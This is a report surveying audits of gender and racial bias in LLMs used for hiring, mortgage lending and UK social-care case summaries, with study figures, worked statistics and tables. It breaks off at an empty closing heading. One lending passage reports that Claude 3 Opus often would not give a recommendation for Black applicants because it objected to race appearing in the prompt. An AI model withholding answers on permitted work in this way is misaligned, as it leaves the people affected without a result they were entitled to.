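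Allan and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically introduce a biased system into important decisions to study its effects. When companies do this by accident, commercial secrecy and concern for reputation make the effects hard to study. But organisations that already use LLMs could keep the source documents, the model's text and the final decision together. A care service could then have independent assessors read the original notes for a sample of past cases and check whether people whose summaries left out a serious need received fewer hours of help.

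## Hiring

Job applicants use LLMs to write résumés, and employers use LLMs to sort them. A model can therefore affect the same application twice, first by choosing what the résumé emphasises and then by scoring it. Audits usually test only the scoring, by submitting the same finished résumé under different names.

### Résumés that models write

*Automating inequality?*, a study by researchers at Bocconi University in Milan, tested both steps. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published it on 16 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models each write 60 résumés for each of 98 occupations, 35,280 in total, and randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the prompts. Antipov, in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026), lists the models as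 OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, xAI's Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

The women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties that seldom lead to promotion. These descriptions are favorable, but a résumé is short, so a line about supporting colleagues through a software change may take the place of a line about leading it. A recruiter who wants a manager will look for leadership.

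The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a separate program to guess which gender the prompt had specified. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The remaining wording was a proxy, a detail that isn't itself a protected trait but signals one. The models wrote this text for invented applicants, so the result doesn't show how easily an employer could identify a real applicant's gender. A trained program can also pick up patterns that no recruiter would notice.

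The résumés differed less by gender when the models received detailed information about an applicant's education and experience. This suggests that some of the slant comes from models filling in missing details. A prompt like "write me a résumé for a warehouse manager" leaves the model to invent nearly everything, which it has much less need to do when given a full work history. Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* (2025) describes a similar effect in ChatGPT, which presented hypothetical women as younger and less experienced than men when the starting information was the same. A real applicant would have to notice that years of experience were missing and add them.

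The slant doesn't appear in every test. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined résumés that LLMs wrote in German and found no broad gender difference in the number of "agentic" words, which suggest ambition or assertiveness, or "communal" words, which suggest warmth or cooperation. Résumés for men and women were also about equally long, as were those for people with German and Turkish names. The paper used a fixed word list, which misses differences expressed in other words, so the Bocconi researchers' program might still have found a pattern in these résumés. But the Bocconi study covered only English, and the models may simply behave differently in German.

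Wording can have a large effect on who gets an interview. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, took real résumés and job postings from before ChatGPT and had three open models rewrite the résumés to suit the postings. He then ranked applicants in pools of 20 by how closely their résumés resembled the posting, which is roughly how some screening software works. A single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five, whereas shuffling the pool at random would replace 75% of them on average.

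Pappalardo's check flagged between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences as unsupported by the original résumé. Even after he removed or replaced those sentences, more than a third of the original top five lost their places. So even a rewrite that adds no false claims can push a candidate off a shortlist. Pappalardo didn't compare men with women, but his result shows why a gender difference in wording could matter to a program that ranks by similarity.

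### Penalties that depend on the occupation

The Bocconi researchers also had the models score the résumés. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold no more than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. Across all 98 occupations, the average gap was close to zero.

Both steps contributed to these gaps. The models scored the same résumé differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender, and the wording models chose when writing the résumés also affected the scores.

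In a simulated first round of screening for the most male-dominated occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass. How serious this gap is depends on the pass rate. If 50% of men pass, 45.2% of women do, a ratio of 0.90, which meets the four-fifths guideline. If only 10% of men pass, 5.2% of women do, and the ratio falls to 0.52.

Other studies have found the same pattern. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) created more than 14,000 CVs representative of the Mexican labour market and changed only the name and stated gender. Women applying to be truck drivers scored higher when presented as men, and men applying to be nurses or primary-school teachers scored higher when presented as women. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), an audit of an early version of ChatGPT, found gender bias only in some occupations and working-hour arrangements. It compares this result with field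 experiments in which human recruiters discriminate against women in better-paid, male-dominated jobs and against men in lower-paid, female-dominated ones.

In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School describes the models as a mirror of the labour market. He adds that a model can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. A woman applying to be an electrician doesn't benefit from the advantage the same model would have given her if she had applied to be a nurse.

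### A racial gap that changed direction

In the United States, the standard way to test employers for discrimination is to send them matching applications under different names. In a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, applicants with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated this kind of test with 14 LLMs in place of the employers.

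The study used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and four pairs of applicants for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Each model was given one applicant at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether that person should get a phone interview.

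GPT-3.5, from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In 953 pairs it said yes only to the applicant with the White name, and in 443 only to the applicant with the Black name. Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether chance could explain this imbalance. The test ignores the pairs with matching answers, because they don't favour either group. If names made no difference, the remaining 1,396 pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses, with roughly 698 on each side. With b and c for the two counts:

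```
χ²  =  (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)
    =  (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443)
    =  509² / 1,396
    =  185.6
```

Subtracting 1 is a small correction that makes the test stricter. Chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 only about one time in 20, so a result of 185.6 practically rules out chance. The four pairs for each job aren't fully independent, but a second calculation that allowed for this led to the same conclusion.

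The test says nothing about how large the gap is. For that, the researchers divided the difference between the two counts by the total number of pairs:

```
(953 − 443) / 24,024  =  2.12 percentage points
```

This is larger than the 1.6-point gap in the experiment with 83,000 applications to large US firms. But percentage points can mislead when callback rates differ. In the 2004 experiment, a gap of about 3 points amounted to 50% more callbacks because employers called so few people. The same gap would matter much less with a model that accepted nearly everyone.

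None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues also compared men with women in 13 of the 14 models. GPT-3.5 favoured men, ten models favoured women and two showed no clear gap. The table gives results for six of the models, in percentage points:

| Model | White minus Black callback rate | Men's minus women's callback rate |
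| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in post-training caused it. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and they too suspect post-training is the cause. If this is right, developers' attempts to remove one bias may have introduced a smaller one in the opposite direction, and the people it disadvantages would still be treated unequally.

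The evidence for a change between generations is weaker than the evidence for the individual gaps, because only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. Differences within a generation were also large. Of two tested Llama models that Meta released within a few months of each other in 2024, the smaller had the largest gap in favour of Black names and the larger had no clear racial gap. Many of the other models were the small, cheap versions that developers sell alongside their best ones, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5 models. An employer who uses a larger model, or lets it reason before answering, could get a different result.

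### Audits that point the other way

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about race. They tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two texts are. They took more than 500 public résumés and job descriptions in nine occupations, added names associated with different groups to the résumés, and checked whose résumés scored as most similar to the job description.

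According to a summary by Pin, a recruitment software company, White names had an advantage in 85.1% of the statistical tests and Black names in 8.6%, and Black men never had an advantage over White men. These are percentages of tests, not of selected candidates, and a test can favour one group consistently but by a small amount.

Embedding models don't answer questions or follow instructions, so the post-training that teaches chatbots to avoid offensive answers may have little effect on which résumés an embedding model scores as similar to a job advertisement. This could explain why Wilson and Caliskan found a bias that Gao and colleagues found only in the oldest chatbot they tested, although the difference in dates could explain it too. In either case, an employer whose software searches résumés by similarity can't assume the software is unbiased because a chatbot got good results.

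*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) found that all 22 models tested chose women more often than men. Rozado gave each model a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked it to choose the better candidate. He then swapped the names and asked again, so that any difference between the CVs would cancel out. Overall, the models chose women in 56.9% of more than 30,000 decisions, according to Newsweek's *AI hiring favors women over equally qualified men, study finds*.

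### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing numbers that measure different things:

| Study | The model's task | What the main figure measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to one applicant | 2.12 points: difference in the share of yes answers |
| Rozado | Choose between two applicants | 56.9%: share of choices that went to women |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Match résumés to a job description | 85.1%: share of statistical tests that favoured White names |
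| Bocconi researchers | Score one résumé | 2.7%: difference in scores in the most male-dominated occupations |

Forcing a model to choose makes a slight preference look larger. Suppose a model rates a woman at 71 out of 100 and an identical man at 70. If the pass mark is 60, both pass and the audit records no gap. If the model has to choose one of them, it picks the woman every time. Employers use both methods, so neither result is wrong, but a preference that hardly affects a first screening could decide who gets the last place on a shortlist.

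The choice of occupations can also change an audit's result. Suppose a model gives men a 2.7% advantage in male-dominated jobs and women the same advantage in female-dominated ones. An audit with equal numbers of each would show no overall bias, but an audit of the same model with 80% female-dominated jobs would show a 1.6% advantage for women. Gao and colleagues selected entry-level jobs by searching titles for words such as "assistant", "coordinator", "associate" and "analyst". They pooled the results, so the gender gaps they found may partly reflect the kinds of jobs that have such titles.

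When a model compares candidates side by side, their order can matter more than their gender. *Fragile preferences* reports that GPT-4o-mini chose women 54.8% of the time, but chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. If both figures come from the same balanced set of comparisons, the model chose the woman about 98% of the time when she was in the preferred position and about 12% of the time when the man was. An audit that always listed women in the same position could therefore report a strong bias for or against them, depending on the position. Experiments by the Manhattan Institute also found that candidate order influenced models' choices.

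Researchers can solve this problem by showing every pair in both orders, but that does not help an applicant. An employer will probably run the comparison only once, and the person in the wrong position loses. The outcome is arbitrary rather than discriminatory if the order is random. But if the software lists candidates alphabetically, it could repeatedly put people with certain surnames at a disadvantage.

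A model may also respond differently to a name than to a stated gender. When the Bocconi researchers used men's and women's names instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still suggested lower salaries for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT-5.4 suggested higher ones. An audit of GPT-5.4 could therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether it used names or stated the applicant's gender. Names can also suggest class, age or nationality, and Lutz and colleagues found that models sometimes misread them.

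Some audits that find no bias may have been unable to detect any. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) argues that the evidence is hard to interpret partly because researchers tend to test a single condition and rarely confirm that their method would detect bias if it existed. If every applicant in a test is so well qualified that the model accepts them all, the test will show no gap between groups even if the model is biased. Researchers can check that a test detects bias by first running it on a program they have deliberately biased, as Steen and Markert did with their "Sexist" summariser.

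Since 2024, audits have more often found no racial gap or a slight preference for Black applicants than a preference for White applicants. The largest preference for Black applicants that Gao and colleagues found was about three points. The average gender gap is close to zero or slightly in women's favour. Taken together, the audits don't support the claim that current chatbots generally prefer White applicants or men. The evidence that women do worse in male-dominated jobs and men in female-dominated ones is stronger than the evidence for either average, because it comes from several countries and models and matches how human recruiters behave.

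A gap of a few points is small compared with the difference that experience or qualifications can make, but an applicant may face it at every employer that uses the same model.

### Salary advice

People also ask chatbots what salary to ask for. *Study finds AI gives men and women different salary negotiation advice* (Broderick, October 2026) reported on research suggesting that the advice changes with the user's gender. In the Bocconi study, when the models knew an applicant's gender, they recommended salaries that were 1.6% lower on average for women than for men with comparable details, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186 a month, or more than $2,200 a year.

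In the same study, men and women had nearly equal average scores, so an audit of screening results would have missed the difference in pay. An employer could hire equal numbers of men and women and still pay the women less because they asked for less.

Carrasco Farré points out that the gap is much smaller than the actual pay gap between men and women. It may also partly reflect real salaries, since a model that has learned what women typically earn could repeat this as a prediction. But someone who asks what to request in a negotiation needs to know what the job is worth, and advice based on what women usually earn reflects past underpayment. The Bocconi researchers warn that an applicant may take the figure as an objective valuation and never learn that a man would have received a higher one.

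Negotiation advice also includes tactics, not just a figure. Suppose a chatbot tells both a man and a woman to ask for $5,000 a month, but advises him to open with a higher number and mention a competing offer, and advises her to express enthusiasm and be flexible. The recommended figures are the same, but he will probably end up with more money. To detect this, researchers have to compare which tactics the model includes for each person (inclusion bias) and how it describes them (linguistic bias).

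### What swapping names leaves out

A name-swapping audit gives both applicants the same finished résumé. This isolates the effect of the name, but it also means the audit can't detect bias introduced when a résumé is written. In the Bocconi study, a woman's résumé could lose points because of wording that a model had chosen for her. If an auditor put a man's name on that résumé, it would lose the same points, and the auditor would find no gap.

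The same thing happens with a rule that disadvantages a group without mentioning it. Suppose a model marks down anyone who has been out of work for two years. If applicants called Emily and Greg both have that gap, the model marks them down equally, so the test shows equal treatment. But in most countries women are more likely to have taken time off to look after children, so the rule would exclude more women from a real pool of applicants. Detecting this requires real applications, or at least résumés that differ in the ways that people's working lives do.

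A one-word answer also doesn't show how the model would describe the candidate. Recruiters who use an LLM often want a summary or a list of strengths, and two candidates who both get a yes may be described very differently. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) counts the adjectives that models use for candidates with matched résumés. In the study's "regular" setting, 5.6% of GPT-3.5's adjectives for Hispanic women were about warmth, compared with 3.9% for Hispanic men. Adjectives suggesting agency, such as drive or independence, made up 17.0% for the women and 18.5% for the men. The differences for Arab, Asian and Black candidates were in the same direction.

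In the "senior" setting, the pattern for Black candidates reversed. Adjectives about agency made up 19.8% of those used for Black women and 18.1% for Black men, but adjectives about competence made up 11.1% and 14.2%. An overall comparison of men and women would hide this, just as an average across occupations hides opposite penalties. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and differences of one or two percentage points in vocabulary may not change a recruiter's mind. The method is still useful because it examines the text a recruiter would read.

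The study also compares the five job titles that a model suggests for a man and a woman with the same résumé, and counts how many of his are missing from her list. This measures an omission that no yes-or-no question could detect. A woman who never sees "site manager" among her suggestions may not apply for the job, and if she doesn't, she won't appear in any record of rejected applicants.

Comparing the résumés a model writes for men and women doesn't show which gender it treats as the default. The Bocconi researchers' registered plans, described by Elass (2024) in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, therefore include a third condition in which the model isn't told the applicant's gender. If the résumé for an engineer of unspecified gender closely resembles the man's, and the one for a nurse of unspecified gender resembles the woman's, the model is treating engineers as men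 and nurses as women by default. An applicant who leaves out her gender to avoid bias could then get a résumé written for the gender the model associates with the job.

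## Lending

US lenders have to give applicants their reasons for turning them down, which US employers usually don't have to do. Audits of lending can therefore compare the explanations applicants would receive as well as the decisions.

### How lenders use LLMs

Mortgage lenders use AI to sort documents, assess risk and support underwriting, the process of deciding whether to lend and on what terms. According to industry figures cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), 38% of lenders used AI in 2024, and 63% of those relied on other companies' products. The figures don't separate LLMs from older statistical software.

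Accounts of how much lenders use AI also differ. In October 2025, *Many Lenders Starting Slow With AI Adoption* (Ivey, 2025) reported that many lenders hesitated to rely on AI for issuing loans. Eight months later, *Fannie, Freddie AI Rules Raise Stakes For Mortgage Lenders* (Palfreyman, 2026) described AI as embedded in everything from borrower intake to pricing.

Few lenders, if any, seem to let an LLM make the decision alone. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, write that LLMs are not normally used on their own to model credit risk, and that they usually predict less well than established methods on tables of numbers. They see more potential in using an LLM to extract information from text and pass it to a conventional model. Lenders' practice could change, since *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes a specially trained LLM that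 decides mortgage applications almost as accurately as a strong conventional model and explains its decisions.

Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders, and its *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) requires those lenders to have written AI policies and to disclose on request which types of AI they use and for what. The rules took effect on 6 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*. The disclosures go to Fannie Mae rather than the public, so outside researchers still have to test how LLMs would treat borrowers without knowing how often lenders use them.

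### An audit built from real applications

In November 2026, Agarwal and colleagues published an audit based on mortgage applications from 2023 that lenders had denied in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. All the applications came from census tracts (areas of a few thousand people) where at least half the residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian.

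The study matched each tract with one in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% White and had a similar income level, which produced 8,373 counterfactual pairs. Both versions of an application had the same income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). They differed only in the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area and the percentage of its residents who belonged to a minority.

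Four open models with seven or eight billion parameters approved or denied each version. When a model denied one, it also chose from nine standard reasons that lenders use in reports to the government. With five states and three groups, there were 15 comparisons for each model:

| Model | Average gap in denial rates | Denial rates for Hispanic tracts in New York and matched White tracts | Comparisons with significantly more reasons for minority tracts |
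| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 points | 54.7% and 34.0% | 14 of 15 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 points | 50.4% and 37.3% | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 points | 59.0% and 54.2% | 8 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 points | 20.9% and 20.9% | 12 of 15 |

The gap between 54.7% and 34.0% was the largest in the audit. Llama 3.1 denied the minority-tract versions significantly more often in all 15 comparisons (McNemar's test), and Llama Open Finance, a version of the same model with extra training on financial text, did so in 13. Mistral's decisions hardly changed with the neighbourhood, but it gave more reasons when it denied the minority-tract version.

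The design probably made the decision gaps larger than they would be in practice. The prompt listed the tract's minority share among eight application details, which may have led models to treat it as relevant. Software given only an address would have to infer the racial mix. The prompt also left out credit scores, savings and employment history because the public records don't contain them, so the neighbourhood made up more of the available information.

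The sample also matters because lenders had already denied all of these applications. Many were probably weak or borderline, and a small nudge can change the decision on a borderline case. The same models might show smaller gaps among ordinary applicants, most of whom lenders approve. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that observable risk factors explained most of the racial difference in real lenders' denials. The remaining gap was 1 to 2 percentage points, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least some of it.

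Agarwal and colleagues add that lenders are more likely to use larger or proprietary models than the four they tested. They also put the prompts in a format that three of the models had not been trained on, which can affect how closely a model follows instructions.

### Reasons for a denial

Under US law, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its principal reasons. The official commentary on this rule, as described in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), says that when a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal one. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated that the duty also applies to decisions by complex algorithms.

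The duty to give reasons is meant partly to discourage discrimination, since a lender that has to state its real grounds can't easily hide an unlawful one. Applicants also use the reasons to decide what to do next. An applicant told that her debts are too high for her income can pay off a car loan before reapplying, or point out that the lender counted a debt she had already cleared. If the reason given is "Other", she doesn't know what to fix or dispute, and might spend a year saving for a larger deposit when the real problem was a missing tax form.

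Mistral treated the neighbourhoods most differently in how often it made this omission. Among 78 New York applications that it denied in both the Hispanic-tract and White-tract versions, it gave "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of the Hispanic-tract versions (about 40) and 7.7% of the White-tract versions (about 6). The sample is small, but "Other" was significantly more common for minority tracts in 11 of Mistral's 15 comparisons.

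The nine codes are only categories, so a lender could still write a fuller reason in its letter to the applicant. But an employee who relied on the model's answer would have nothing specific to write. The regulation requires specific reasons, and Agarwal and colleagues consider an unexplained "Other" close to breaking it. The problem also predates LLMs. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis analysis of denials from 2018 to 2021, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, lenders gave "Other" more often to applicants of colour than to comparable White applicants.

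Some of the specific reasons had no basis in the application. Llama Open Finance cited credit history in 52.6% of denials for Black tracts in Georgia and 45.9% for the matched White tracts, although the prompt contained no credit information. Qwen2.5 cited the debt-to-income ratio, which was in the prompt, slightly less often for minority tracts in five comparisons. An applicant from a minority tract could therefore get a longer list of reasons that was less likely to include one the lender could support.

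To check whether the models were copying real underwriting, Agarwal and colleagues compared their reasons with the original lender's:

```
overlap  =  number of reasons both gave / number of reasons either gave
```

If the lender cited only debt and the model cited debt, collateral and "Other", the overlap is 1/3. Average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. In three of the models, the overlap averaged 0.01 to 0.02 lower for the minority-tract versions, even though the lender had seen exactly those versions. So most of the reasons the models added for minority tracts were not ones the lender had given.

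A longer list of reasons can be more useful. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family whose application for US public housing fails for two reasons: their assets are above the limit, and they own a suitable home. Google's Gemma 4 12B mentioned only the assets. Its explanation was true, but a family that acted on it and reapplied would be refused again.

Arunkumar V tested 20 LLMs on rules for public benefits and computer access. When several reasons applied, the five most advanced models cited enough of them for a new application to succeed in 92% to 99% of cases, while the weakest did so in 23%. A good explanation includes every real obstacle, but the applicant's finances were the same in both versions of the mortgage audit, so the extra reasons there couldn't reflect extra financial problems.

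### Explanations in full sentences

A lender can also let a conventional model make the decision and have an LLM explain it. A common method, SHAP, calculates how much each detail of an application contributed to the model's decision. Most applicants can't interpret a SHAP value of +0.135, so an LLM turns the numbers into a letter.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested five LLMs on this task, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1. They used 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. The LLMs wrote about each person three times: once with traits such as sex and age, once without them, and once with a trait swapped.

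When the prompt included these traits, the LLMs gave some groups less explanation or described their cases more negatively. These groups had historically faced discrimination or were stereotyped as doing worse in that field. In this report's terms, the first difference is inclusion bias and the second is linguistic bias. Both can arise even if the decision was fair, because the LLM writes the explanation after another model has made the decision.

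The LLMs also made plausible but false statements, which certain details in an application tended to trigger. Those details were more common in some groups' applications, so the errors were too. Hiding the protected traits mostly removed the differences in coverage and tone but didn't solve this problem. The credit data came from 1970s Germany, so the study is better evidence that such differences can occur than of how large they would be for today's borrowers.

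### When the prompt states the applicant's race

Earlier mortgage tests usually told the model the applicant's race. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025, first released in 2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues made six versions of each of 1,000 real applications, combining two races with three credit scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones, and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher.

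The effect on approval was about the same as that of lowering a White applicant's credit score by 120 points. The gaps were wider for riskier loans. For an applicant with a score of 654 and an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

All eight models in the study suggested higher rates for Black applicants, but their approval decisions varied. Llama 3 approved nearly everyone. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for almost all White applicants but only 74% of Black ones, even after repeated attempts. When researchers did not restrict its replies, it often objected to race being included. This resembles the selective refusals in tests of harmful requests, except that here a refusal would leave the applicant without a recommendation.

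The gaps shrank when Bowen and colleagues replaced the stated race with a less direct signal. With distinctively Black or White names, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap fell to 1.3 points and its interest-rate gap to 0.10 points. When the application named the city with the state's largest or smallest Black population share, the interest-rate gap was 0.06 points and there was no clear difference in approvals. These gaps are far smaller than the largest ones in Agarwal and colleagues' audit. One likely reason is that a city is a weaker signal of race than a stated minority percentage. The two studies also tested different models, so comparing them can't establish how much the prompt matters.

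*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) tested five open models from 2024 on 197 simulated applicants. Adding financial information could reverse the racial gap in the rates offered. Given only race and a credit score, Command R offered Black applicants interest rates 0.97 percentage points lower than those it offered White applicants. With income, debts and loan details added, it offered Black applicants rates 0.23 points higher. With this fuller profile, all five models offered Black applicants higher rates than White applicants, by 0.05 to 0.32 points.

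Cook and Kazinnik also replaced race with the applicant's university, comparing Howard, a historically Black university, with Brigham Young. With the fuller profile, the gaps fell to between 0.01 and 0.16 points. University is an imperfect proxy for race. Nearly all Brigham Young students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so a model could be responding to religion, or to the universities' reputations.

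### Tests of newer models

More recent tests with names have found little or no bias in lending decisions. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 12 credit files, each presented under 40 different names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, approved or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. No racial or gender gap remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In lending, however, the test could have missed a ranking difference smaller than about 0.13 places.

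In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) had four models decide on loans and choose a price tier. They found small but consistent group differences in hiring, but not in lending. Vohra and Ravikiran took their credit files from this benchmark, so the two studies aren't independent.

Tripathy and Buckmann, researchers at the Bank of England, found no difference in Gemma 3 12B's decisions across 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with Black-associated and White-associated names. But the names produced different patterns inside the model, and artificially strengthening that difference reversed many decisions. They also had another LLM rewrite the prompt repeatedly until the model became biased against Black-associated names, though the prompt never openly asked for bias. A model that shows no bias with one prompt may therefore show bias with the wording that a lender uses.

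None of these three studies varied the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood, so they can't show whether newer models respond to it as the small ones did. Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models only for numbers, not explanations. Mistral 7B would have looked nearly unbiased in such a test, because its unequal treatment was almost entirely in the reasons it gave.

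## Welfare and social care

British councils assess an older or disabled person's needs to decide how much care they receive. The assessor relies partly on the person's file, which may go back decades and be too long to read in full. Rickman cites a review of cases in which people suffered avoidable harm because workers didn't know about important details in their records. An LLM that summarizes the file could help, provided it keeps those details.

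More than half of England's local authorities use LLMs to support social workers, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025). Many use them to write new entries as well as to summarise old ones. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a count of 85 authorities with AI transcription tools in social care. MHCLG, the ministry responsible for local government, is developing its own tool with five councils, according to its *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026).

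### From a conversation to a case note

These tools summarise conversations as well as transcribing them. Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes* describes the process for one of them. A social worker records a conversation on a council device, and a speech-recognition program turns it into text. An OpenAI model then drafts a summary. The social worker checks and edits the draft and pastes it into the council's case-management system as the official note. Staff use these notes when they assess needs, plan care and decide on follow-up. The project covers up to 6,000 hours of conversation in a year.

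The draft that Magic Notes writes strongly affects which parts of a long conversation the next reader sees, although the tool makes no decisions itself. The supplier deletes its data within 120 days, while the note stays on file. After that, nobody can compare the note with what the person said unless the social worker has saved the transcript.

### Men and women with the same needs

Rickman used 617 care notes called "pen portraits", short accounts of people's needs that social workers in one London borough wrote between 2010 and 2020. Originally, 361 were about women and 256 about men, and the people's average age was 82. Rickman used Llama 3 to correct the spelling and make a copy of each portrait with the gender changed, and discarded any pair whose sentences didn't match in number and length.

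Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. Gemma and Llama 3 were from 2024. The other two, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, were from 2019 and served as benchmarks. Gemma had the largest gender differences:

| Gemma's wording | Summaries of men | Summaries of women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical-health terms | 15,065 | 14,391 |
| Mental-health terms | 3,623 | 3,351 |
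| "Unable" | 373 | 276 |
| "Complex" | 167 | 105 |
| "Disabled" | 18 | 1 |
| "Despite" | 478 | 753 |
| "Text" | 2,726 | 5,042 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms in its summaries about men than in those about women. Across 3,702 summaries for each gender, that is roughly one extra term in every five or six of the men's summaries. The average difference is small, but the omissions may be uneven, so that some women's summaries lose a fact that would have decided their case.

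In one pair, Gemma wrote that Mr Smith needed a reassessment after "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck". The matching sentence from the female version was "The text describes Mrs. Smith's current situation and her healthcare needs." The sentence about her leaves out both the fall and the fracture, which makes this a case of omission (inclusion bias).

Another pair shows framing (linguistic bias). Gemma wrote of the man, "Mr. Smith has dementia and is unable to meet his needs at home", and of the woman, "She has dementia and requires assistance with daily living activities." Both sentences describe a person with dementia who needs help, but the first suggests that he can't go on living at home, while the second suggests that she could manage with regular visits from a carer.

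The word "text" is common in the women's summaries because Gemma often began them by describing the document instead of the person. These openings use up space in a short summary, which may be one reason Gemma left out women's diagnoses, though Rickman didn't test this. Gemma's summaries of women were also more positive in tone, and a cheerful account of a woman's health can lead to her getting fewer hours of care.

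If a diagnosis appears only in the man's summary, the model either dropped it from the woman's or invented it for the man's. Rickman checked every summary for 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original notes. He found 18 invented diagnoses, 11 of them in summaries about women, out of about 1.6 million possible cases (29,616 × 54). This rate makes inventions look rarer than they are, because most of the 54 terms would have been irrelevant to any one person. But 18 inventions across four models can't explain why Gemma alone used 674 more physical-health terms for men than for women, so omission from the women's summaries is a much more likely cause.

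The check covered diagnoses, not judgements such as "complex". If a social worker never described a medical history as complex, Gemma may have overstated the man's condition rather than understated the woman's, but she would still seem to need less help than he did.

The older models' summaries differed less consistently between women and men, but individual sentences could be damaging. BART wrote in one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" and left this out of the matching summary for a man. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few to rule out chance. Rickman points out that a single sentence like this could still affect how a care professional responds to the woman.

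Llama 3 used 13,618 physical-health terms for men and 13,696 for women, and showed no significant gender differences in themes or individual words. A council could therefore have avoided Gemma's problem by choosing another free model of similar size. The council would still have had to test that model on its own task, because other research cited by Rickman found higher gender bias in Llama 3's summaries of Wikipedia content.

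Rickman obtained similar results for Gemma and Llama 3 with about 400 artificial case notes. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on current models. Newcastle's tool uses an OpenAI model, which Rickman didn't test, and he didn't measure decisions about care. An assessor who visits Mrs Smith may notice what the summary left out, although Rickman doubts that a visit would entirely undo the first impression.

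The portraits were at most 500 words long, and a full file is harder to summarise because the model has to identify which of many notes still matter. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 on case notes from a Canadian child-welfare agency. The model could trace themes through the notes, but it failed to identify which ones were relevant to the goals set for a family, especially in complex cases.

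### Tests that found less bias in summaries

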